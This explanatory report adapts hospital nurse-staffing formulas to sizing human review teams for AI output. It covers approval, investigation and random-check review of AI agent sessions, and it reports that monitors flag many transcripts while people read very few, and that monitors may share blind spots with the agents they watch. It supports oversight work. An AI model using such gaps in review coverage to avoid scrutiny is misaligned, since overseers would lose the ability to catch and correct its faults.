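# Estimating how many human reviewers an AI oversight process needs, using hospital nurse-staffing formulas as a template

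## What human review of AI output is, and why nurse staffing is a model for it

In human review of AI output, people examine what an AI system has written, decided or done and judge whether it is acceptable. The output may be a chatbot's reply, a summary of a medical record or a change to software. It may also be an agent session, which is one complete run of an AI agent, including everything the agent read, wrote and did. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task step by step, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Companies that build or use AI systems rely on human review to catch faults that automatic checks miss.

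An AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but an expert then needs hours to check it, according to Tate and Yang in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, a commentary from Victoria University of Wellington. They reckon that the person drafting a document used to do about 80 per cent of the work and the reviewer the rest, and that the shares have since swapped. These are rough impressions rather than timings. Still, they raise the question of how many people an AI lab must employ to check a given volume and kind of output, which the lab has to settle when it draws up a budget.

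Hospitals face the same kind of question on every ward. They usually sort patients by the care they need, assign nursing time to each class, and convert the total into a number of nurses to employ. Whether a lab can do the same depends first on what its reviewers are meant to do.

### Four kinds of review

"Review" covers four jobs with different purposes: approval, investigation, random checks and grading. Each job's purpose determines how much work it involves, so a lab that treats them as one job cannot estimate the workload for any of them.

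In approval, a person has to say yes before an action takes effect. For instance, the agent stops and waits before it deletes a database or sends money. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI agents, calls for human judgment when an action is high-stakes or irreversible, or when the agent needs an ambiguity resolved, and lets routine work continue without it. This is partly because people review worse when requests for approval come too often or under time pressure. Approval also delays the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's figure that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Much of that waiting is presumably for instructions rather than approval, but it shows why a lab is under pressure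 to answer quickly or to stop asking for approval.

Investigation happens after the event. Software, often another AI model, flags outputs that look wrong, and people look into some of the flags. The share that people read can be very small. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's own publications that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. More software filters and summarises the flags, and people read about 50 transcripts. That is one flag in 2,000, and between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI runs comparable monitoring over its own coding agents. The reviewers' workload depends on how readily the software flags outputs and how many flags the lab chooses to open.

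Random checks estimate how often outputs are faulty. Reviewers pick outputs at random, whether or not a monitor flagged them, and count the faults. Investigating flagged outputs cannot provide this estimate, because they are not a representative sample and because, as Pistillo and colleagues warn, monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. The sample size depends mainly on how rare faults are and how precise an estimate the lab wants. It hardly depends on the total number of outputs, so a lab whose output grows tenfold does not need ten times as many random checks.

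Grading is a form of review in which people score an AI system's answers and developers use the scores to train the next model. For example, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for a programme with the internal codename Project Lily. The contractors read real users' ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate and criticise the replies. Internal documents that Cox saw show them training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like. The contractors do not see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they can see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about a user. It also notes that OpenAI acknowledges on its privacy filter page that the filter can miss identifying details.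 Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

The staffing estimate covers approval, investigation and random checks, which are meant to find faulty outputs and do something about them. It leaves out grading, such as the work contractors do in Project Lily. The replies they grade have already reached the user, and a low score does not recall them. A contractor may notice something alarming, and a sensible lab would provide a way to report it, but the job would be the same if no reply were ever dangerous. The amount of grading depends on how much training material the developers want. A lab that counted its graders as overseers could report hundreds of reviewers while almost nobody was checking what its agents did.

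### What the law requires

Regulation has not settled how many reviewers an AI oversight process needs. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which it defines by their use. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as biometric identification, and Annex I lists regulated products, such as medical devices, that may contain AI. Being powerful does not by itself make a lab's internal coding agent high-risk under the Act.

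The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the human tendency to over-rely on its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

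Neither article sets a staffing number. The closest is a rule in Article 14 on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses. The rule sets a minimum number of people per decision but does not set the size of a team, so the same minimum applies whether a deployer has ten matches a day or ten thousand. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

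The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, largely because the technical standards were late. High-risk systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on applying both articles. These might cover staffing in more detail, but the Commission is not required to include it.

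This looseness is typical of the field. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, analysed 37 British and EU policy documents on AI in public services and found that both sets call for testing and oversight, but that the EU documents leave providers important choices about what to measure and what result is good enough. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, objects that rules such as Article 14 assume that reviewers can scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is. A regulator could perhaps argue that a reviewer with ten seconds per output lacks the "necessary support", but the Act does not specify how many seconds would be enough.

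### Why nursing

A lab can't look up how many reviewers it needs in the research on AI oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who work with AI agents, describes most of the literature as either conceptual or limited to controlled experiments on rather artificial checking tasks. Researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI systems in real workplaces. A lab that needs a figure now has to borrow a method from a field with a longer record, and nursing is a good candidate.

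Demand in nursing varies, and a count of patients does not capture it. Two wards with 28 occupied beds each may need quite different numbers of nurses, because their patients differ in acuity: how ill a patient is, and so how much skilled nursing attention the patient needs. AI outputs differ in a similar way, and they can also arrive in bursts. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose reviewers get through about 50 transcripts a week. At that pace the backlog would take 100 weeks to clear. (They grant that reviewers could speed up in an emergency.)

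Skilled staff are scarce in both fields. Nurses take years to train, so a hospital cannot train more in time for a busy week in January. Reviewers of specialised AI output are also experts in their subject, and at the organisations Tate and Yang spoke with, unrealistic expectations were burning them out and driving them away. Tate and Yang fear that more junior colleagues, who are more willing to trust AI-written text, will replace these experts and approve it quickly. If they are right, understaffing also lowers the quality of later reviews.

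Understaffing also does harm that is easy to overlook. Many studies have found higher patient death rates where there are fewer nurses. For review work, the best evidence comes from patent offices, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves protection. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions cut the time they could spend on each application. After being promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. A lab should expect reviewers with too much to read to become more lenient too.

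Hospitals and researchers have published, tested and criticised methods for staffing wards for more than half a century, and the criticism is as useful to a lab as the methods. A nursing formula gives the establishment, which is the number of staff a hospital must employ to fill its daily rota. This is larger than the number on duty because it includes an uplift, a percentage added to cover leave, training and sickness. Guidance on AI oversight has begun to call for similar figures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations define the most work a reviewer can sustain in a given period at each level of risk, and that the system slow down, pause its low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers when the load exceeds that limit. A staffing formula is one way to work out when the load will exceed the limit and how many more reviewers would delay that.

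Nursing differs from AI review in two ways that affect every step of the calculation. First, changing a dressing is much the same task each time, but one agent session may take five minutes to check and another, on a similar assignment, may take an afternoon. Second, a nursing lapse can be grave, but it usually harms only one patient. A fault that a reviewer misses in an AI system may spread to everyone who uses it, so the harm is much harder to bound.

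### The basic equation

The calculation uses a few terms. A review tier is a class of AI outputs that are reviewed the same way because the lab judges their risk to be similar. The review rate is the share of outputs in a tier that a person examines. A reviewer-hour is one hour a person spends examining AI output, excluding breaks, meetings and training.

In words: for each tier, multiply the number of outputs by the review rate and by the minutes that one review takes. Add up the tiers and divide by 60 to get reviewer-hours. In symbols,

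$$H = \frac{1}{60}\sum_{i} V_i \, r_i \, m_i$$

where *H* is the reviewer-hours needed in a period, say a week, *V* is the volume of outputs in tier *i* in that period, *r* is the review rate as a fraction between 0 and 1, and *m* is the minutes per review. The minutes have to be those of a review done to the depth that the tier requires. With the minutes that hurried reviewers happen to take, the equation would only confirm whatever staffing the lab already has.

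Naito gives a close precedent, defining the load on reviewers as the number of outputs that need review multiplied by the reviewer time per item. Naito holds that substantive review is possible only while this load stays within the time available. Beyond that point, reviewers leave some outputs unread or read each one less thoroughly. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, and it is best used to calculate how much reading a lab has committed itself to, since it doesn't measure whether the reading does any good.

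The review rate has no real counterpart in nursing. A ward has to nurse every patient, so hospitals in effect work with a rate of 1. A lab chooses what share of transcripts people read, and that choice can affect the number of reviewers it needs more than everything else in the calculation. Anthropic has 100,000 flagged transcripts a week. Suppose, for illustration, that reading one takes ten minutes. At the present rate of about 50 a week, or one in 2,000, the reading would take a little over eight reviewer-hours, which is one person's working day. Reading every flagged transcript would take about 16,700 reviewer-hours, or some 444 people who read for 37.5 hours a week and do nothing else.

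The rate is set differently for each kind of review. For approval, it is 1 within the tier, because every action that the rules send to a person must get an answer. For random checks, it follows from the sample size. For investigation, it depends partly on software, so a lab can end up with a rate that nobody chose. Yorke had the model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the British parliament into 21 topics under eight reasonable set-ups, and in each one sent an answer to a person if the model's confidence score was below 0.99. Accuracy varied only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent across the set-ups, but the share of answers sent for review varied from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent. With 100,000 outputs and six minutes per review, the lowest share would require 90 reviewer-hours and the highest 4,100. Some of the spread may be an artefact, since in certain set-ups the procedure could read the score before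 the model had reached its final answer, but a lab could make the same mistake and base its hiring on the result.

Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the hours for its tier, and a careless volume estimate can make the hours wrong even if the minutes are estimated carefully. The next sections explain the hospital calculation on which the equation is modelled, then examine each factor.

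## How hospitals turn patient needs into a number of nurses

### From head counts to classes

In 1937 the National League of Nursing Education, an American professional body, studied 50 hospitals and recommended 3.5 nursing hours per patient day. This measure is the number of hours that nursing staff work on a ward in a day, divided by the number of patients. By this standard a ward with 28 patients gets 98 hours of nursing a day, whether the patients are recovering from minor operations or close to death. Simborg (1976) reported in *Rational Staffing of Hospital Nursing Services by Functional Activity Budgeting* that many American hospitals still based their nursing budgets on this figure, and that most of the others used a version adjusted to local habit.

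An alternative came from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. In 1956 the hospital set up a group for operations research, which is the use of mathematics to run large organisations. In Berkowitz's *Interview with Charles Flagle* (1998), the group's director, Charles Flagle, recalls that the shortage of nurses was the hospital's most acute problem. The group's solution was to leave patients where they were and direct nursing time to those who needed the most care. Flagle says nurses had always done this by intuition, but nobody had formalised it enough for the administration to allocate nurses centrally.

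R. J. Connor, who was writing a doctoral dissertation at Hopkins, worked out how. Connor sorted patients into three classes by things a nurse can easily observe, such as whether patients could walk, were continent and could feed themselves. Connor then observed the care they received and found that each class took a repeatable number of nursing hours on average. With those averages, a hospital only has to count the patients in each class:

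$$\text{hours needed} = n_1 h_1 + n_2 h_2 + n_3 h_3$$

where *n* is the number of patients in a class and *h* is the average hours of care for that class. Such a method is called a patient classification system. The formula is the basic equation for review, with classes in place of tiers and a review rate of 1. Connor, Flagle and three colleagues published their report in 1961, according to the references in *Some Origins of Operations Research in the Health Services*. The Hopkins studies also showed that the number of patients on a ward is a poor guide to the nursing they need, which undermined the 3.5-hour standard.

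Other hospitals and companies soon devised systems. The research review *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2020) mentions a 1973 bibliography with over 1,000 studies and a British government review that counted more than 400 systems by 1982. Hospitals were slower to use them, and Simborg thought it unlikely that more than a small percentage did. *A Study to Develop a Methodology* (Duffy, 1975), a thesis written for a hospital in San Antonio, cites a study of five hospitals, each with a different classification method. In all five, staffing still followed the number of patients more closely than it followed their classes.

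Simborg's more basic objection was that timing nurses at work tends to "formalize what exists". On one medical ward at Hopkins, observers found registered nurses spending about 30 per cent of their time on direct care of patients, 62 per cent on indirect work such as paperwork and preparing medicines, and 8 per cent idle. They spent under 2 per cent of their time talking to patients. Studies of the same wards had found that staff failed to carry out at least 15 per cent of doctors' orders. Average hours measured on such a ward leave out the work that nobody did, so a hospital that uses them to set staffing will continue to leave that work undone.

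### Judgement and fixed ratios

A hospital can ask experienced nurses how many people each shift needs instead of timing nursing work. Telford set out this approach, known as the professional judgement method, in Britain in the 1970s. Telford's contribution was the arithmetic that converts the resulting daily rota into an establishment, the number of nursing posts needed to fill it.

*Selecting and Applying Methods for Estimating the Size and Mix of Nursing Teams*, a handbook for nurse managers, uses the example of a surgical ward with 15 beds. The managers decide on three nurses in the morning, three in the afternoon and two at night. The morning and afternoon shifts overlap by 30 minutes so that nurses can hand over their patients, and the afternoon and night shifts overlap by 15 minutes. If each shift lasts eight hours before these overlaps, the ward needs 64 nurse-hours a day. Keeping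 three nurses on for each hand-over adds 2.25 nurse-hours, for a total of 66.25 a day, or about 464 a week.

A whole-time equivalent is one full-time job's worth of staff, here 37.5 paid hours a week. The rota therefore takes 12.4 whole-time equivalents if nobody is ever away. With an uplift of 22 per cent, the ward has to employ 15.1 to keep eight nurses on the daily rota. The two hand-overs take up half a post. A lab can use the same arithmetic with its own figures for leave and working hours, because it doesn't depend on what the staff do during their shifts.

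The arithmetic doesn't show whether three nurses were enough in the first place. Some hospitals compare their wards with similar ones elsewhere, as Britain's Audit Commission did for many years. But Griffiths and colleagues warn in their review that people often base their sense of how many staff a ward needs on how many it has had. If the comparison wards are all short of nurses, a shortage will look normal.

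Fixed ratios replace the judgement about each ward with a standard for each type of ward. The standard may be patients per nurse or nursing hours per patient day, which are easy to convert between. For example, one nurse for every five patients around the clock is 24 hours divided by 5, or 4.8 nursing hours per patient day. Ratios are easy to apply and inspect, but the ward types tend to be broad, such as "intensive care" or "general medical and surgical", and hide differences in acuity. Some recent versions also count admissions and discharges, which take nurses' time without changing the number of occupied beds.

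### Classes with multipliers: one ward worked through

The Safer Nursing Care Tool is the most widely used method in England, and about 80 per cent of the National Health Service's acute hospitals reportedly use it. It derives directly from the Hopkins method but has five classes instead of three. At least once a day, nurses assign each patient to a class based on acuity and on dependency, meaning how much help the patient needs with daily activities such as eating and washing. Each class has a multiplier, the number of staff to employ for one patient of that class.

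*Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool to measure nurse staffing requirements* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2020) describes how to convert the multipliers into daily hours. The multipliers cover direct care, other ward work and the uplift. They come from observations of about 40,000 episodes of care on wards that met a set standard of quality. Excluding the worst wards from the averages partly addresses Simborg's objection, but it can't show that the remaining wards had enough nurses.

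This example uses a ward with 28 patients and the multipliers from the 2014 edition of the tool. The last column gives the daily nursing hours that each multiplier implies.

| Class | Patients | Multiplier | Staff to employ | Hours per patient per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: ordinary ward care | 6 | 0.99 | 5.94 | 4.3 |
| 1a: acutely ill or unstable | 8 | 1.39 | 11.12 | 6.1 |
| 1b: stable, but dependent on nurses for most daily activities | 12 | 1.72 | 20.64 | 7.6 |
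| 2: needs closer monitoring or support for one organ | 2 | 1.97 | 3.94 | 8.7 |
| Whole ward | 28 | | 41.64 | 6.5 |

The ward needs an establishment of about 41.6 whole-time equivalents, counting both registered nurses and nursing assistants. To find how much care that provides on an ordinary day, remove the 22 per cent uplift, multiply by the weekly hours of a full-time job and divide by the days in a week:

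$$\frac{41.64}{1.22} \times \frac{37.5}{7} \approx 183 \text{ hours a day}$$

This is about 6.5 hours per patient day for 28 patients. It averages 7.6 people on duty at any moment, though a real ward would have more by day and fewer at night.

Dividing 41.64 by 1.22 removes the uplift. Subtracting 22 per cent instead leads to 174 hours a day, which is about nine too few, or more than a full shift. This mistake is easy to make in any staffing calculation that includes a percentage for absence.

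The result for the example ward is plausible, though somewhat low. Griffiths and colleagues applied the tool for a year on 81 wards in four English hospital organisations. In three of the four, the average requirement was between 7.0 and 7.4 hours per patient day, with individual wards ranging from 5.9 to 10.2.

Staffing depends heavily on the mix of patients. If the same 28-bed ward had twelve patients in class 0 and six in class 1b, it would need 37.3 whole-time equivalents, over four fewer. Class 1b has a higher multiplier than class 1a, although its patients are in less immediate danger, because helping a stable patient to wash, eat and turn over takes longer than watching an unstable one. Since multipliers measure time, a lab that sorts its outputs by risk should not assume that the riskiest ones take longest to review.

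The fifth class, class 3, is for patients who need advanced help with breathing or support for several organs. Its multiplier in the 2014 edition is 5.96, or about 26 hours of nursing a day, which is slightly more than one nurse at the bedside around the clock. One such patient would add 14 per cent to the ward's establishment.

A 2023 edition revised the multipliers and added classes for patients who need constant one-to-one observation, so a hospital should not use the 2014 values to set its current nurse staffing. The calculation is the same in both editions.

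Hospitals also should not base their establishment on a single day. The tool's handbook recommends classifying patients on at least 20 days, and hospitals usually repeat the exercise twice a year. The split of 6, 8, 12 and 2 should therefore be read as an average. Whether 20 days are enough and whether 6.5 hours would satisfy the nurses on the ward are both questions about the tool's accuracy.

### Scores and nurses' own ratings

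A nurse who assigns a patient directly to one of five classes must weigh many things at once. Indicator systems break this judgement into parts. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, the nurse ticks the clinical indicators that apply to a patient, and software adds up their weights. The total places the patient in one of six types, each with its own range of nursing hours (Brigham and Women's Hospital, 2016).

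A French scale, SIIPS, converts the score directly into minutes. *Revision of hospital work organization using nurse and healthcare assistant workload indicators*, a study of 23 departments in one institution, describes how nurses rate a patient's need for basic care, technical care and relational care (informing and supporting the patient and family). Each rating is worth 1, 4, 10 or 20 points, and each point equals 8 minutes and 20 seconds. An independent patient scores 3 points, or 25 minutes a day, and a completely dependent one scores 60 points, or 500 minutes. A patient with 4 points for basic care, 10 for technical care and 1 for relational care would need 125 minutes.

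The weights in such systems usually come from timing studies or expert opinion. RAFAELA, which many hospitals in the Nordic countries use, instead sets the staffing level from what the ward's own nurses consider a reasonable load. It works in four steps:

1. Nurses rate each patient from 1 to 4 on six dimensions of care, using a scale from the Finnish city of Oulu, so a patient scores between 6 and 24.
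2. The ward adds up its patients' points for the day and divides them by the number of nurses who worked, which gives the points per nurse.
3. For several weeks, nurses also rate their own workload on a scale from −3 to +3, where 0 means that it was about right.
4. An analyst fits a straight line to the two sets of figures and reads off the points per nurse at which the rating is 0.

If the line is

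$$\text{rating} = a + b \times \text{points per nurse}$$

the right load is −*a*/*b* points per nurse, and the number of nurses needed is the day's total points divided by that load. Suppose that *a* is −6 and *b* is 0.25. The right load is then 24 points per nurse. A ward with 28 patients who average 12 points each has 336 points, so it needs 14 nurses over the day.

Basing staffing on nurses' ratings of their workload avoids having to decide how many minutes a point is worth, but it relies heavily on their sense of what is reasonable. If the staff had grown used to heavy days and rated 28 points per nurse as about right, the same patients would appear to need only 12 nurses. A lab could copy the procedure within a few weeks by asking reviewers to rate each shift. However, a workload that reviewers find comfortable may still be too heavy for careful review, because they can tell whether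 they felt rushed but not which faults they missed.

### Timed tasks

A hospital can also add up the work each patient needs instead of sorting patients into classes. In GRASP, a commercial system still widely used in the United States, a nurse writes a care plan of separate tasks for each new patient. Each task has a time standard, the minutes allowed for doing it once. The patient's workload is the total time for all the tasks, with each task counted as many times as it occurs.

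The software company Infor gives a worked example in its documentation for a similar product. In one part of a day, a patient needs 13 kinds of care, including an admission assessment at 21.68 minutes, four checks of vital signs at 2.27 minutes each and four rounds of incontinence care at 11.37 minutes each. The total is about 167 minutes, or 2.8 hours, and incontinence care makes up more than a quarter of it. The list shows how the time is divided among tasks, although nobody could time nurses' work to the hundredth of a minute.

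Simborg valued this openness, and proposed a version of the method for hospitals whose computers already held a list of every patient's tasks. The computer would multiply the tasks by their standard times, and managers would add time for work that depends on policy, such as patient education. In a trial on one Hopkins ward, the morning shift needed between 90 and 104 hours of care on each of four days. On the first day, doctors' orders took 39 per cent of the 90 hours and patient education took 4 per cent. Managers could then see that doubling patient education would add about as many hours as cutting the work on doctors' orders by a tenth would save, and debate whether the change was worthwhile. They couldn't see such choices in a classification system, which gives only one total for each class. Simborg warned against relying on the trial's figures because it was so brief.

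The drawback is that the lists take time to keep. Some task-based systems track more than 200 elements of care. *A Comparison of Two Patient Classification Systems* (Delafosse, 1985) reports that the US Army's Sherrod System took a nurse about 20 minutes per patient, which made it practically unusable. Classifying every patient once on a 42-bed ward like the one Delafosse studied would have taken about 14 hours. The army replaced the Sherrod System with one developed for the navy, which put patients into six categories using only the nine activities that most affected nursing time.

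Researchers still combine the two approaches. *Nursing Workload and Optimal Staffing in Medical and Surgical Wards*, for example, times nurses' activities from a structured list and sorts patients into groups with a 29-item scale. Even a long list of patients' tasks leaves out work that isn't for any particular patient, such as ordering supplies or attending meetings. Most systems add a fixed percentage or number of hours for this. The US Army's *Nursing Care Hour Requirements Charts* set direct hours for each of six patient classes and separate indirect hours for each of seven types of ward, because an intensive care unit and a psychiatric ward have different amounts of indirect work.

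### The World Health Organization's method

All the methods so far start from patients in beds. The World Health Organization's Workload Indicators of Staffing Need method starts from the work a clinic or hospital does in a year, so it also works for vaccinations, births and outpatient visits. It is probably the closest match to AI review, where the work arrives as separate items.

The calculation begins with available working time, the hours one person actually works in a year. A nurse who could work 260 days but loses 50 to holidays, sickness and training works 210 days, or 1,575 hours at 7.5 hours a day. Planners then set an activity standard for each main activity, which is the time a trained and motivated worker needs to do it to a professional standard under local conditions. Under this definition, planners can't simply copy the pace of an overworked clinic.

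The method then makes two kinds of allowance. Work that everyone in the job does, such as keeping records, takes a percentage of each person's time. Work that only some people do, such as supervising students, goes in as a number of hours. In symbols, the staff required are

$$N = \frac{1}{1-c}\sum_j \frac{Q_j t_j}{A} + \frac{s}{A}$$

where *Q* is the number of times the staff carry out activity *j* in a year, *t* is the hours it takes each time, *A* is the available working time, *c* is the share of time that goes on common support work and *s* is the yearly hours of work that only some staff do.

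A clinic might have 18,000 antenatal visits a year at 20 minutes each and 1,050 home visits at 90 minutes each. The home visits take 1,575 hours, which is one nurse's working time for the year, and the antenatal visits take 6,000 hours, or 3.81 nurses. If records and meetings take 20 per cent of everyone's time, the clinic needs 6.01 nurses to cover these visits instead of 4.81. One nurse also spends 315 hours a year supervising students, which adds 0.2 and brings the total to about 6.2. If the clinic employs five nurses, it has about 80 per cent of the staff it needs. The method uses this ratio to compare the pressure on different clinics.

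Dividing by 0.8 to allow for common work adds 25 per cent rather than 20, because the people hired to do the extra visits also have to attend meetings. In a lab, *Q* would be the number of reviews in each tier and *t* the time each review takes, while *c* would cover the breaks, meetings and training that a reviewer-hour excludes.

### Employing nurses and deploying them

A hospital may decide how many nurses to employ once or twice a year, based on average patient needs, and decide where to send them before every shift, based on the patients who are there. In their review, Griffiths and colleagues criticize published accounts of staffing tools for often leaving unclear which of these decisions a tool is for. The Safer Nursing Care Tool was designed for deciding how many nurses to employ, but hospitals increasingly use it to judge daily demand as well.

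The same multipliers can be used both to set a ward's establishment and to estimate its need on a given day, but only with some care. They include an uplift to cover staff who are on leave or off sick, so a manager planning a shift needs the daily hours with that uplift removed. In their study of the 81 wards, Griffiths and colleagues also added extra hours for patients who needed constant one-to-one supervision when they estimated the need on a given day. They didn't add these hours when they estimated the establishment, because the multipliers in use at the time already included an average amount of this care.

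A ward with the right number of nursing posts can still have too many or too few nurses on a given shift. Simborg points out that the number of nurses present varies even when the number of posts is fixed, because of weekends off, holidays and sick leave. Patients' needs also vary, and they do not rise and fall with the number of nurses present. Tien (1974), in *Methods for Assessing Inpatient Nurse Staffing Requirements*, adapted the Hopkins model to New York City's public hospitals and modelled the two sources of variation separately. Tien recommended that each hospital keep a floating pool of nurses who can go wherever the need is greatest.

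Daily decisions also require up-to-date data, which nurses must spend time collecting. Brigham and Women's Hospital classifies its patients on arrival and then once per shift. Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH), in *Intensive Care Unit* (2016), objected to a requirement to do the same. Its nurses had classified patients once a day for many years, and it argued that doing so more often would take them away from direct care. It also stressed that its tool supports nurses' clinical judgement rather than replaces it.

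A lab has to make both decisions. Its annual budget depends on the average number of reviewer-hours it expects to need, and each morning's rota depends on how many flags came in overnight.

### Legal minimums

Some governments set a minimum level of nurse staffing. A hospital still uses a formula to work out how many nurses its patients need, but if the result is below the legal minimum, it must provide the minimum.

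In the best-known example, California's Assembly Bill 394 led to limits on the number of patients per nurse, which took effect in 2004. The limit is now five patients per nurse on ordinary medical and surgical wards and two in intensive care. *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Quality of Care*, an evidence review for the law, drew on published research, state hospital data, a panel of experts and a survey of hospitals. An older survey, published by the California Health Care Foundation (2017), found that staffing before the limits ranged from 5 to 12 patients per registered nurse on day shifts and from 6 to 26 at night.

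California hospitals must meet a minimum nurse-to-patient ratio. They must also use a patient classification system, and add nurses when it shows that patients need more care than the minimum provides. The minimum still protects patients if a hospital's classification system underestimates how many nurses they need.

A legal minimum can require more registered nurses than a staffing formula implies. Under California's limit, the 28-bed ward in the worked example would need six registered nurses at all times, or 144 registered-nurse hours a day. The English formula gives 183 hours, but for registered nurses and assistants together. In two of the hospitals that Griffiths and colleagues studied, registered nurses made up 51 and 56 per cent of the staff on average, which would be 93 to 102 registered-nurse hours on this ward. Neither country's figure is necessarily wrong, because their hospitals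 divide work between nurses and assistants differently. But a minimum means little unless it specifies which staff count towards it.

In May 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates US nursing homes, adopted a short-lived national minimum of 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day. At least 0.55 of those hours had to come from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides, and a registered nurse had to be on site around the clock. A home with 100 residents would have needed 348 hours of nursing a day, including 55 from registered nurses.

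The standard never came into force. Two federal district courts struck down its main provisions in 2025, and in July of that year Congress barred CMS from enforcing them until 30 September 2034. CMS then removed them through its *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), which took effect on 2 February 2026. It argued that the standards were the same for every home, regardless of residents' needs or the local supply of nurses, and that they could force rural and tribal homes to close. The objection about residents' needs is weaker against a rule like California's, which combines a minimum with a classification system. The objection about supply is harder to answer, because setting a minimum does not increase the number of nurses available.

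The remaining federal minimum is much lower. A nursing home must have a registered nurse for at least eight consecutive hours a day, seven days a week, whether it has 20 residents or 200, unless it has a waiver. Many states also set their own minimums. *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families*, a report published in late October 2026 by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic minority staff, cites a projection that the 2024 rule would have saved 13,000 lives a year. Senate Democrats have introduced the Nurses Belong in Nursing Homes Act to ensure that homes always have a nurse present.

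## How accurate the nursing formulas are

The Safer Nursing Care Tool gave the 28-patient example ward an establishment of 41.6 whole-time equivalents. The decimal place suggests more accuracy than the tool has. The hospital may have classified its patients on unusual days, or another tool might allow more time for the same patients. Even without these problems, 41.6 may be too few staff to nurse those patients well. Hospitals have used such tools for decades and researchers have studied each kind of error, so a lab can learn roughly what to expect from a staffing formula at its best.

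### Different tools, different numbers

In a 1992 study, O'Brien-Pallas, Cockerill and Leatt used five systems to estimate how much care the same 256 patients needed. Griffiths and colleagues report in their review of staffing tools that the five sets of estimates correlated highly, but that their averages ranged from 6.65 to 11.18 hours per patient day. For a ward with 28 patients, and with the same working week and uplift as before, the lowest average gives about 42 whole-time equivalents and the highest about 71, so changing the classification system could by itself add about 29 posts to the ward.

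The high correlation sounds reassuring, but it says little about how many nurses to employ. Suppose that one tool puts three wards at 5, 6 and 7 hours per patient day, and another puts them at 8, 9.6 and 11.2. The tools agree on which ward is busiest and that it needs 40 per cent more care than the quietest. Their correlation is perfect, yet the second tool requires 60 per cent more nurses on every ward. In general, if

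$$\text{second estimate} = a + b \times \text{first estimate}$$

the correlation is 1 for any *a* and any positive *b*. It gives no clue as to which tool, if either, has the level right.

Developers often rely on correlations to validate their tools. In nearly all the recent examples that Griffiths and colleagues list, the developers compared the tool's results with what was in effect nurses' own judgement of the workload.

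Tools that count more kinds of work tend to give higher estimates. In one comparison in the review, a system based on acuity and dependency estimated six more hours of care a day than a fixed allowance per patient. In another, a new system with extra categories of care and revised timings gave twice the estimate of a simpler one. This is probably because each added category, such as admissions, adds minutes that the simpler tool left out. If developers instead divided the total hours nurses work among more factors, the total would stay the same and only its distribution among patients would change.

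A longer task list is not necessarily more accurate. A nurse who checks a patient's breathing while helping the patient wash does two listed tasks in the time of one. A lab that times every step of a review separately and adds up the results could overestimate its workload in the same way.

The standard times are also averages of very different values. According to the review, a group of Belgian researchers is among the few to report the spread. They found that the middle half of times for settling a bedridden patient ranged from 5 to 25.75 minutes. Such differences may cancel out over a whole ward, but Griffiths and colleagues found no research that establishes whether they do.

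Nurses also have to classify patients consistently. They can do so with several of the systems, but according to the review, agreement may be considerably lower in daily use than in a controlled study. Researchers who tested RAFAELA in university hospitals before its introduction found satisfactory agreement hard to achieve. A tool that worked well elsewhere may therefore not give consistent ratings on another hospital's wards.

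### How many days a ward has to measure

Even a perfect tool would give a slightly different establishment if a hospital sampled different days. Griffiths and colleagues measured this error for the Safer Nursing Care Tool in their year-long study of 81 wards. For each ward, they drew 1,000 random samples of 20 days, the recommended minimum, and calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the establishment, which is roughly the range containing the estimates from 95 per cent of such samples. They then repeated this with larger samples.

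| Days sampled | Average width of the interval (whole-time equivalents) | Wards with an interval of 2 or less | Wards with an interval of 1 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.9 | 27 of 86 | 3 of 86 |
| 40 | 2.1 | 56 of 86 | 7 of 86 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 74 of 82 | 31 of 82 |
| 180 | 1.0 | 73 of 77 | 53 of 77 |

(The number of wards exceeds 81 because the researchers treated a ward as two if its use changed during the year. It falls in the lower rows because some wards had too few days of data.)

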